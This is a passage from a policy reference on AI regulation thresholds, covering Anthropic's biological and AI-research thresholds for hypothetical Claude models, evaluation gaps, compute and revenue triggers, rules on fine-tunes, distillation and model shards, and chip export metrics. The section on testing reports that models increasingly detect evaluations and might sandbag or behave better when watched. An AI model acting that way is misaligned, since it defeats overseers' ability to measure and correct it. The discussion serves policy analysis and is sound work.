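OpenAI's Critical level stands out because it can constrain a model the company has no plans to release. All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have them for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has one for harmful manipulation.

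A company may commit more firmly to a threshold than to what it will do when a model crosses it. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the old policy had presented some of those industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments. At CB-2, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with the model or with stolen weights, but it does not promise to meet that standard itself. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. OpenAI similarly reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The argument has some force, but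 it makes the consequence of crossing a threshold depend partly on what competitors do.

### Two Claude models and biological weapons

The CB-2 threshold concerns a well-resourced team, with perhaps millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that wants a new weapon able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model meets the threshold if the team could use it to get from design to deployment without recruiting the leading specialist, one of a few hundred or so, that it would otherwise have needed. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023, so later models do not raise it.

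Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, based largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that it fell short of CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes the main evidence, an exercise in which teams used the model on a task involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Most participants said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without Mythos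 5.2, and 15 eight-hour days is 7.5 times as long. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how new its ideas were and cited only superficially relevant literature.

These results fit Anthropic's decision. The time saved shows that Mythos 5.2 makes capable people faster, but CB-2 is about replacing a specialist's judgment, and the model did badly at that. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will settle the matter. Without a pass mark, each model can be slightly better than the last and still be judged below the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

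Anthropic also revised the definition of CB-2 in May 2026, saying the change was meant to track the threat more closely. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier wording described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. The change looks important for Mythos 5, which came later. Anthropic placed that model below CB-2 even though it thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a threshold based on help might well have covered it.

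The classification may have changed little in practice, because Anthropic had already gone beyond CB-1. It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and wider coverage is most of what its plan requires at CB-2. The safeguards also vary by customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity filters, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

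Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and pass them to a weaker model. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. So the safeguards that a threshold triggers can change a great deal after the decision about the threshold. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tested models from ten developers over a month with 542 biology prompts. Most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%.

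### How tests miss an ability

Testers can only report the abilities they manage to draw out. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. If a model completes a difficult step in a weapon design on 10% of attempts, a single attempt would probably fail, but a user who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Still, teams in the Mythos 5.2 exercise reported significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so people with better tools might have got more out of it.

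The most realistic tests are also small and slow. In the bacteriophage task, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. With so few participants, the true share could plausibly be from about 54% to 96%, and the answers were only opinions. Automated tests are easier to repeat, but reviewers at MCNAIR who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. They also criticised Anthropic's dependence on human-intensive evaluations.

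Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. A suspicious model might behave better than usual in a test of its conduct, or deliberately underperform in a test of its abilities (known as sandbagging), and either would make the results unreliable. Hiding a skill through long sessions with many experts is probably harder than deliberately failing a quiz, so the human exercises offer some protection against sandbagging. But Anthropic says the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be more aware of tests, and have stronger covert capabilities, than the company believes.

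Even a perfect test comes late, because once there is a model to test, someone can steal its weights, and the developer's staff may already be using it. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. OpenAI's Critical level addresses the delay in principle, but the company would have to test partly trained versions of a model and guess how much further they would improve.

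### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

The developer runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its own product needs expensive safeguards. It also rates the remaining risk.

With Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from very low to low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Its argument for the new rating begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which gets weaker as models improve. Mowshowitz notes that Mythos 5.2 showed stronger covert capabilities, though Anthropic did not think they were strong enough to invalidate the argument.

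Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the part of the August risk report that deals with automated AI research, for which Anthropic has a separate threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, a company's models meet this threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing normally give a ninefold gain each year, the doubled rate gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice, and it revised the definition in April and July.

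In September Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading a related investigation by colleagues, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

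Four days later, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Mowshowitz objects that the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which does not rule out a doubling. The next day Anthropic told investors, in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

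The episode supports both sides of the argument over self-assessment. Anthropic gave outsiders sensitive data and eventually declared that it had met its own threshold. But it made that declaration after METR had questioned its earlier view, and it warned investors that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that heavy redactions made checking harder, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

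If a risk report covers "highly capable" models that meet this threshold and Anthropic redacts it significantly, at least one external reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see the private version and publish an assessment. This is a stronger check than self-assessment alone, but Anthropic decides whether its redactions are significant and chooses the reviewers, with the approval of the trust that oversees it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits, and auditors could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest. The paper describes the top two levels as infeasible for now, so a law with a capability trigger would have to rely partly on what developers choose to disclose.

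### Model size

A parameter count avoids most of these problems. The developer knows it before training, and anyone with the weights can check it in minutes. The EU AI Act uses size as supporting evidence in a recital, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 included "tens of billions of parameters" in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, alongside high performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk.

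Size is still a worse proxy than training compute. Two models with 100 billion parameters count as equal in size even if one was trained on ten times as much text, and so used ten times as much compute. Developers can also distil a large model's abilities into a small one. For models like Model M, regulators also have to specify which parameters count. Parameter counts are therefore more useful for practical questions, such as how much hardware someone needs to run stolen weights, than for judging how dangerous a model is.

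### The size of the developer

California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both the model and the developer. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". All frontier developers must publish certain information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Large ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and give the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models.

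New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. The 2026 amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose Alder, the start-up behind Model M, has raised $3 billion from investors but has annual revenue of $60 million. It spends $340 million on computing power to train a successor using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's original test would have covered Alder, but the revenue test exempts it from the heaviest duties. An established software company with annual revenue of $600 million would have those duties for the same model.

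Revenue is a practical threshold because companies already keep audited accounts, a regulator can read the figure without understanding AI, and a firm that earns $500 million can afford a compliance department. But revenue measures ability to pay and is a weak indicator of danger. It also takes effect late, since a company whose sales pass $500 million in February doesn't count as large until the following January.

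Spending on compute is closer to the activity that worries regulators, but it is harder to measure consistently. At the European Commission's assumed speed for an H100 chip, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost $112 million at a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour. New York's spending figure and its compute threshold would therefore have covered roughly the same projects. If the price of computation then halved, $100 million would buy nearly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A fixed spending threshold thus corresponds to more FLOP as hardware gets cheaper, even while better algorithms get more out of each operation. A company that owns its chips would also have to put a price on using them.

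Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that regulation should focus mainly on the company, with triggers such as its total spending on AI research and development. Both later contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which makes a related case for auditing whole organisations. Risk depends on security, staff decisions and internal use as well as on the model, and a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. An auditor who tests only one released model can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the company.

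Anthropic's research threshold is a good example. The acceleration came from the company's whole research operation, and Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased model was further ahead than Mythos 5.2. A rule that applied only to released models would miss much of this. But limiting the rule to big companies would miss a small firm that fine-tuned a powerful open-weight model for virology, and would do nothing about a model after its weights had spread.

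*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares four types of threshold, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to make the model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as benchmark results) and the model's impact (such as how many people use it). The EU AI Act includes a threshold of the last type. The Commission can consider a model's reach when designating it as having systemic risk, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

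The California experts consider generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable at present. A company's overall size is a poor guide to its models, since a company with a small staff can train a leading model and a very large company in another industry may train only minor ones. This objection applies much less to SB 53's revenue test, which only sorts developers that have already passed the compute threshold, than to a rule based on revenue or headcount alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure, spending on AI research, also largely avoids it. The experts advise lawmakers to decide on the goal first and to be ready to replace the metric, as well as change its value, when it stops serving that goal.

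### Combining triggers

If compute is only a first filter, capability tests can then determine which models need safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a similar approach for deciding who may use a model. It places each model in the highest tier indicated by its training compute, dangerous abilities, autonomy or intended field of use, so compute can raise a model's tier but never lower it. Tests for dangerous abilities mostly determine whether a model belongs in the top tier, which only vetted organisations could use.

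How a rule combines its tests determines which errors it makes. If it restricts only models that both tests flag, it misses more dangerous ones. For example, if a compute filter catches 80% of dangerous models and the capability test catches 90% of those, the rule catches only 72%. If it restricts any model that either test flags, it restricts more harmless ones. Two independent tests that each flag 10% of harmless models would together flag 19%. MAIAM requires only one test to flag a model, which suits a rule about access to the most dangerous systems better than one that would impose heavy costs on every developer it covered.

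Testing many models would also take a lot of labor. If the 32 participants in the two Mythos 5.2 tasks were different people and each worked for 16 hours, the exercise took 512 hours, not counting grading. Repeating it for the more than 200 models that Epoch AI expects above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 would take over 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full time for a year, for one exercise in one field. A regulator could save most of that time by testing families of similar models together, but would then have to judge when a new version differed enough to need its own test.

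Lawmakers also have to decide whether safeguards apply while tests are under way or if the results are inconclusive. If safeguards start only after a test finds a dangerous ability, a developer gains by testing badly. If they apply until tests show that the ability is absent, as with Claude Opus 4, the developer has a reason to run convincing tests but could still choose easy ones. To address this, MAIAM proposes that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify the results. SB 53 costs the state far less. It uses compute and revenue to select companies, then requires each one to set and publish its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

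## Whole models, parts and derivatives

The thresholds described so far apply to "a model", but by the time of release Model M's developer would have hundreds of saved files, and anyone with a copy of the weights could make more. A rule has to specify which of these files count as Model M, which are new models and which are neither. That classification ought to depend on what someone holding the file could do with it.

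### Seven forms of one model

The table gives sizes for Model M. The number of shards and the sizes of the add-on and the distilled model are illustrative.

| Form | Size | Can the holder run something of similar ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of weights | 4.8 TB | Yes |
| Checkpoint (a copy saved during training) | 4.8 TB | Nearly, if saved late; no, if saved early |
| Compressed copy, with 4 bits per weight instead of 16 | 1.2 TB | Usually, with a small loss |
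| One shard of 48 | 100 GB | No |
| Small add-on trained for the model | 5 GB | Only with the base model |
| Fine-tuned version | 4.8 TB | Yes, and it may be better in one field |
| Distilled model with 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | Partly, depending on what it learned to copy |

Training software saves checkpoints so that a crash doesn't ruin weeks of work. A checkpoint from halfway through Model M's pre-training has used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But someone with the training data and 20,000 H100 chips could finish pre-training from it in under 11 days. A checkpoint from the end of pre-training is even more sensitive, because it has most of the finished model's knowledge and none of the post-training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

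Compression usually means quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. It changes almost every number in the file, so software searching for exact copies of Model M would not detect the compressed version. It also reduces the number of chips needed to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the full weights need at least 60 chips and the compressed copy needs 15.

Developers split large models into shards because no single chip can hold them. One shard is useless alone, but 47 of Model M's 48 shards might be worth nearly as much as the whole. If the missing shard contains parameters that the model uses only for some tokens, the rest may run immediately with some loss of quality. If it contains a layer that every token passes through, whoever holds the rest would have to train a replacement, which should still cost far less than training the whole model. An engineer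 can also split a file mathematically into two halves that each look like random noise, so that neither holder has any part of the model until they combine the halves.

How dangerous a file is depends partly on what its holder already has. An adapter, for example, stores a small set of extra numbers that adjust a base model's behaviour, and it does nothing without that model. But if the base model is open-weight, the adapter is the only part a person still needs, and a five-gigabyte adapter can turn a general model into a specialist in virology.

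### The European one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't define which modifications create a new model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

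For Model M, a third of the training compute is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the model on another 10 trillion tokens. That would occupy 20,000 H100s for a week and cost about $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute, as the European Commission intended. Its *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high, and the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

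The criterion applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never produces a new model. Under the preliminary guidelines, in contrast, an original provider would have had a distinct model after modifications using about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Model M's developer would have passed that figure after 5 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of its original training, and might have had to document a new model every few weeks.

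If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines supply fallback figures, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025) gives these figures as one third of 10²³ FLOP in general and one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

Someone modifying Model M who knows its training compute can use up to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but someone who has no way of knowing can use only 3.3 × 10²⁴. The gap is much wider for larger models. A third of Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4 is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the fallback figure. A developer that keeps its training compute secret may therefore impose a stricter threshold on its customers, although a modifier that can make a reasonable estimate must use that estimate.

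The Commission usually limits the duties of a modifier that becomes a provider to documenting the modification, including the new training data. But Slaughter and May report that if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models. Model M is presumed to have systemic risk.

The rule is a sensible way to decide who should write the documentation, because the original developer can no longer describe a model properly once another company has done a quarter or more of its total training. It works less well as a measure of danger. The experiment that removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B cost under $200. At $2 per chip-hour, $200 buys about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thirty-thousandth of Model M's one-third figure. Removing the safeguards from a larger model would cost more, but not thirty thousand times more.

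The Commission has some room to respond, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test mentions systemic risk. It could argue that a modification that uses little compute but removes safeguards is a significant change. But in its own FAQ, the Commission tells companies that they become providers "specifically" when they exceed one third, so a company that relied on this could reasonably object. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

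The rule also seems to apply to each modifier separately. Suppose one company adds 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to Model M and passes the result to an unconnected company, which adds another 5 × 10²⁴. Together they have added more than half of the original compute, but neither has crossed the threshold.

### Three American rules

California's vetoed SB 1047 used fixed figures instead of a proportion. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Casper and colleagues see why regulators might want such a separate threshold, since modest further training can substantially alter a very capable model.

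Below that threshold, the fine-tuned version was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that it did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rule left no gap in responsibility, but it made developers answer for strangers' work, which is hard when the strangers are paying customers and nearly impossible once the weights are public.

SB 53 has no separate threshold for derivatives. Its count of training compute includes later modifications, so successive modifications can turn a model into a frontier model. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, counts compute the same way. Under both laws, however, a "frontier developer" is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass 10²⁶ operations.

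Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights, and a second company trains it further with another 5 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model, but on the natural reading it has no frontier developer, and nobody has to publish anything about it. New York treats a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, which should stop companies from arranging this. Casper and colleagues define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so that they can't split a project by passing a checkpoint between them. Neither definition helps if the two companies didn't coordinate.

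Frontier developers must also publish a new transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. New York's act gives no figure for "substantially". Each large developer sets its own criteria and explains them in its safety framework. New York could tighten this standard more easily than California because its regulators can make rules directly, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes.

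The last of the four rules comes from 4E091, the former US export control on unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule let companies build closed models on published weights without coming under the control, up to a limit. Summaries disagree about the limit, so the Federal Register text is worth checking.

Note 1 to the control exempts such a model unless the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or more than 25% of a reference figure, "whichever is higher". The reference figure is the number of operations that the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's preamble in the same document gives the first threshold as 2 × 10²⁵. A summary on Mondaq gives 10²⁵ operations or 10%, which matches neither the note nor the preamble. The figure in the note applied, because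 the preamble only explains the rule.

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the right numbers but treats the 25% as a share of the operations actually used to train the best open-weight model. If a developer had used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that better methods could match with 2 × 10²⁶, the limit would have been 5 × 10²⁵ under the note and 7.5 × 10²⁵ on the law firm's reading. The percentage had no effect until the reference figure passed 10²⁶, because a quarter of anything smaller is below 2.5 × 10²⁵.

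### One fine-tune under four rules

Suppose Model M's developer publishes the weights. Elm, an unconnected software company, trains the model further with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and sells access to the result in Europe and the United States while keeping its own weights secret. The table also shows what would happen if Elm did the same work on Model M's successor, which took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and cost $340 million.

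| Rule | Line | Elm's version of Model M | Elm's version of the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | One third of original compute | Elm becomes a provider (line at 6 × 10²⁴) | Elm does not (line at 10²⁶) |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ in total | Not a frontier model | Frontier model, but Elm is not a frontier developer |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ and $10 million | Outside the bill | A derivative, for which the original developer has duties |
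| 4E091 (removed) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 25% of the reference figure | Not controlled | Not controlled if the successor's weights are public; controlled if they are secret |

Only the EU's rule gives Elm any duties for Model M, but it gives Elm none for the successor, which has about 17 times the training compute and is probably more dangerous. SB 1047 and 4E091 both put more emphasis on the larger model. The bill made the original developer responsible for what Elm produced. The export control depended on whether the weights were secret, on the view that controlling a light modification of a model anyone can download achieves little.

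That view is sound for most fine-tunes but doubtful for a few. A model fine-tuned on unpublished virology data may be much more dangerous than its public parent, and 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for a great deal of training on such data. All four rules measure the amount of extra training, from which a regulator can infer very little about what the model was trained on.

### Distillation

A distilled model learns from another model's outputs and shares none of its weights, so a rule that applies only to further training of existing weights will not cover it. Anyone with an account may be able to collect the outputs needed to train one.

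The bill that the New York State Assembly first considered in 2025 counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The version that passed that June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted a distilled model only if its compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendments replaced that text with a version that has no distillation clause, so a distilled model now counts only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

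Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) criticises the $5 million figure as a trap for start-ups, but the text that contained the clause imposed safety duties only on developers that met its $100 million spending test. The law firm's example is a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write safety protocols for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. That company would have had a frontier model but none of these duties. A company that distilled 20 such models might have met the spending test.

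The clause's more serious weakness was that it covered too little. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier table on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would cost about $2 million, so the clause would have missed it. The definition also covered only "supervised" techniques, in which the student learns to reproduce examples. A developer that instead used the teacher to grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning could have argued that the definition did not apply.

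4E091's rules were more careful. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add that model's entire training compute. Developers could not avoid this by mixing the outputs of several unpublished models, because they then had to count the one with the most training compute.

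This would have caught large-scale distillation from closed models, but the counted total would have jumped sharply at 10%. Suppose a student was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and its secret teacher with 10²⁶. If 12% of the student's training used the teacher's outputs, the student's total would be over 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the control would apply. At 9%, the total would remain 2 × 10²⁵.

A dispute in 2026 suggests that even 10% may be far too high. That February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text used to train Model M. Training a model of Model M's size on all of it would take 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or a little over $20,000 of computing.

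It is hard to know how much ability those exchanges transferred. The low volume is not much reassurance, because a student model already trained on language and mathematics can learn a good deal from a few well-chosen answers. Still, a rule aimed at these campaigns should probably be triggered by the extraction itself, whatever the student model turns out to be, rather than by the student's training. A US regulator cannot inspect a training run in China, but an American company can sometimes see thousands of linked accounts asking similar questions. It would still be difficult to distinguish extraction from heavy use by an ordinary customer.

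### All or part

A whole-asset trigger applies when someone hands over or holds a complete model. Its main advantage is that it is easy to tell when it applies. A company's lawyer can ask an engineer whether a full copy has left the company and get an answer in an afternoon. The regulator also receives few notices, and most concern something important.

A sender can escape a rule that covers only whole models by withholding a small part of the file, as with the hypothetical rule at the start of this reference. If the file has 48 shards and the sender chooses the right one to withhold, the recipient loses little. The sender could also provide a compressed copy and argue that it is not the same model. Rules on transferring rights can have the same problem. Under the first RAISE text, a buyer took over a developer's duties only if the seller transferred full intellectual property rights and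 kept none.

A partial trigger closes these gaps by applying to components. 4E091 controlled the "parameters" of a covered model and defined these as any value learned during training. Read literally, this would have covered a single shard, and perhaps a single number. The Bureau of Industry and Security also stated that foreign-made weights stayed under the control after further training. It counted both fine-tuning and quantisation, which compresses the weights, as further training.

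The drawback is that engineers constantly move parts of models. If Model M's developer rents its cluster and saves a checkpoint every hour for 21 days, it creates 504 checkpoints. At 48 shards each, that makes about 24,000 files on a cloud company's disks. A duty to notify the regulator 30 days before handing over any part of a model would stop this work. Even a duty to notify afterwards would produce so many notices that the regulator would struggle to find the one transfer that mattered.

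Setting a minimum share has two problems. A sender can stay under a trigger of 10% of the parameters by transferring 9% twelve times, so the rule has to add up transfers over some period to the same recipient and to recipients who are working together. A minimum share also treats all parameters as equally important. Ten percent of Model M might be one useless block of layers, while the 5 GB adapter that makes a public model dangerous is about 0.1% of the size.

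### A functional test

A functional rule would instead apply when a part, together with what the recipient already has or can easily get, gives them a substantial share of the model's ability.

Lawmakers have already used tests like this. The EU guidelines refer to a significant change in capabilities. New York's repealed definition of distillation required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher, but gave no measure of similarity. Export control 4E091 exempted models trained with too few operations to match the best published model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The EU and the export control both attached a number of operations to the capability test, presumably because businesses could not work with the test alone.

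The test gives sensible results for most of the seven forms. It covers compressed copies, fine-tuned versions and late checkpoints, and excludes a single shard. It covers an adapter only if the recipient has the base model. Whether it covers a distilled model depends on how much that model learned from its teacher, which is better than counting all or none of the teacher's compute.

The share of a model's ability that a copy keeps is hard to measure because it depends on the baseline. Suppose Model M scores 80 on a test where guessing scores 25, and a compressed copy scores 76. Measured from guessing, the copy keeps 51 of Model M's 55 points, or 93%. But if the best public model scores 70, Model M gives the recipient only 10 points more than the public model does, and the copy gives 6 of them, or 60%. Both calculations are reasonable. The second suits a rule about danger because it measures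 what the recipient gains, but its result changes whenever someone releases a better public model.

The choice of test matters even more. A small student model might have 30% of Model M's general ability but nearly all of its skill in virology. A functional rule therefore has to name the abilities it covers, and it then has every problem of capability thresholds, including small samples and models that behave differently when tested. A company would also need to know whether the rule covers a model before sending the file, which is a heavy burden for a developer with a minor variant. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may prefer to deal with developers or whole families of models because treating near-identical models separately is often impractical.

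Another gap is that early checkpoints and incomplete sets of shards may perform very poorly but still save their holder most of the work of training. One remedy is to count the training compute a part would save as well as the ability it gives immediately. The halfway checkpoint of Model M might fail every test, but it saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the compute needed to train the model. An incomplete set of shards saves the full 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP minus the compute needed to repair the model. Engineers can estimate these savings without running dangerous experiments.

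The functional test looks useful for writing rules but poorly suited to daily use. A regulator could turn it into a short list of presumptions. Compressed copies, fine-tuned versions and checkpoints past a stated stage of training would count as the model. Shards would count once a recipient, or several acting together, had enough of them to run the model or repair it cheaply. An adapter would count if it gave a listed dangerous ability to a model that the recipient could obtain. Transfers within the developer's own systems, including rented ones it controls, would be exempt, and this exemption would cover the 24,000 files.

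A company could rebut a presumption with test results, and the regulator could apply the functional test to arrangements that the list had not foreseen. One such arrangement is to split a model into two halves that each look like random noise. Neither half alone gives its holder any ability or saves any compute, so the first transfer is harmless on any measure. The second transfer gives the recipient the entire model, and a rule can cover it only if the rule takes into account what the recipient received before.

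## Thresholds for chips and clusters

Chips are easier to classify than models because nobody can copy or compress a chip, or email part of one. Export rules can therefore set a threshold for the performance of a single chip, and other rules and proposals set one for the combined performance of a cluster. US officials have still had to revise the chip thresholds several times, mostly because manufacturers keep designing chips that fall just below them.

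### Total processing performance

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. TPP therefore equals a chip's dense operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length.

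"Dense" matters because advertised speeds often assume a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips weights that are zero in a regular pattern. NVIDIA says that this doubles the standard speed. University of Tübingen's *H100* lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the chip with sparsity, and half that without. The H100's TPP is therefore:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

With 8-bit numbers the chip does twice as many operations, but each counts for half as much, so the TPP is the same. A manufacturer can't change the rating much by choosing a different number format.

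### Performance density

The first US controls, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China only if it scored at least 4,800 on what is now the TPP scale and its connections to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but needed no licence because its connections ran at only 400 gigabytes per second.

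In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the test of connection speed from these limits, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to put a chip under the strictest control. With that change alone, a manufacturer could still have avoided the control by dividing a design into smaller chips. If it divided the H100's design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 3,958, and a customer could buy four and link them.

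BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced transistors. The H100 has an area of 814 mm² and a density of 19.4, and the four small chips would have the same density. Since 2023 the strictest control has also covered any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, which includes all four. A manufacturer could still divide the design into ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 each, but the customer would need ten times as many chips and far more cabling.

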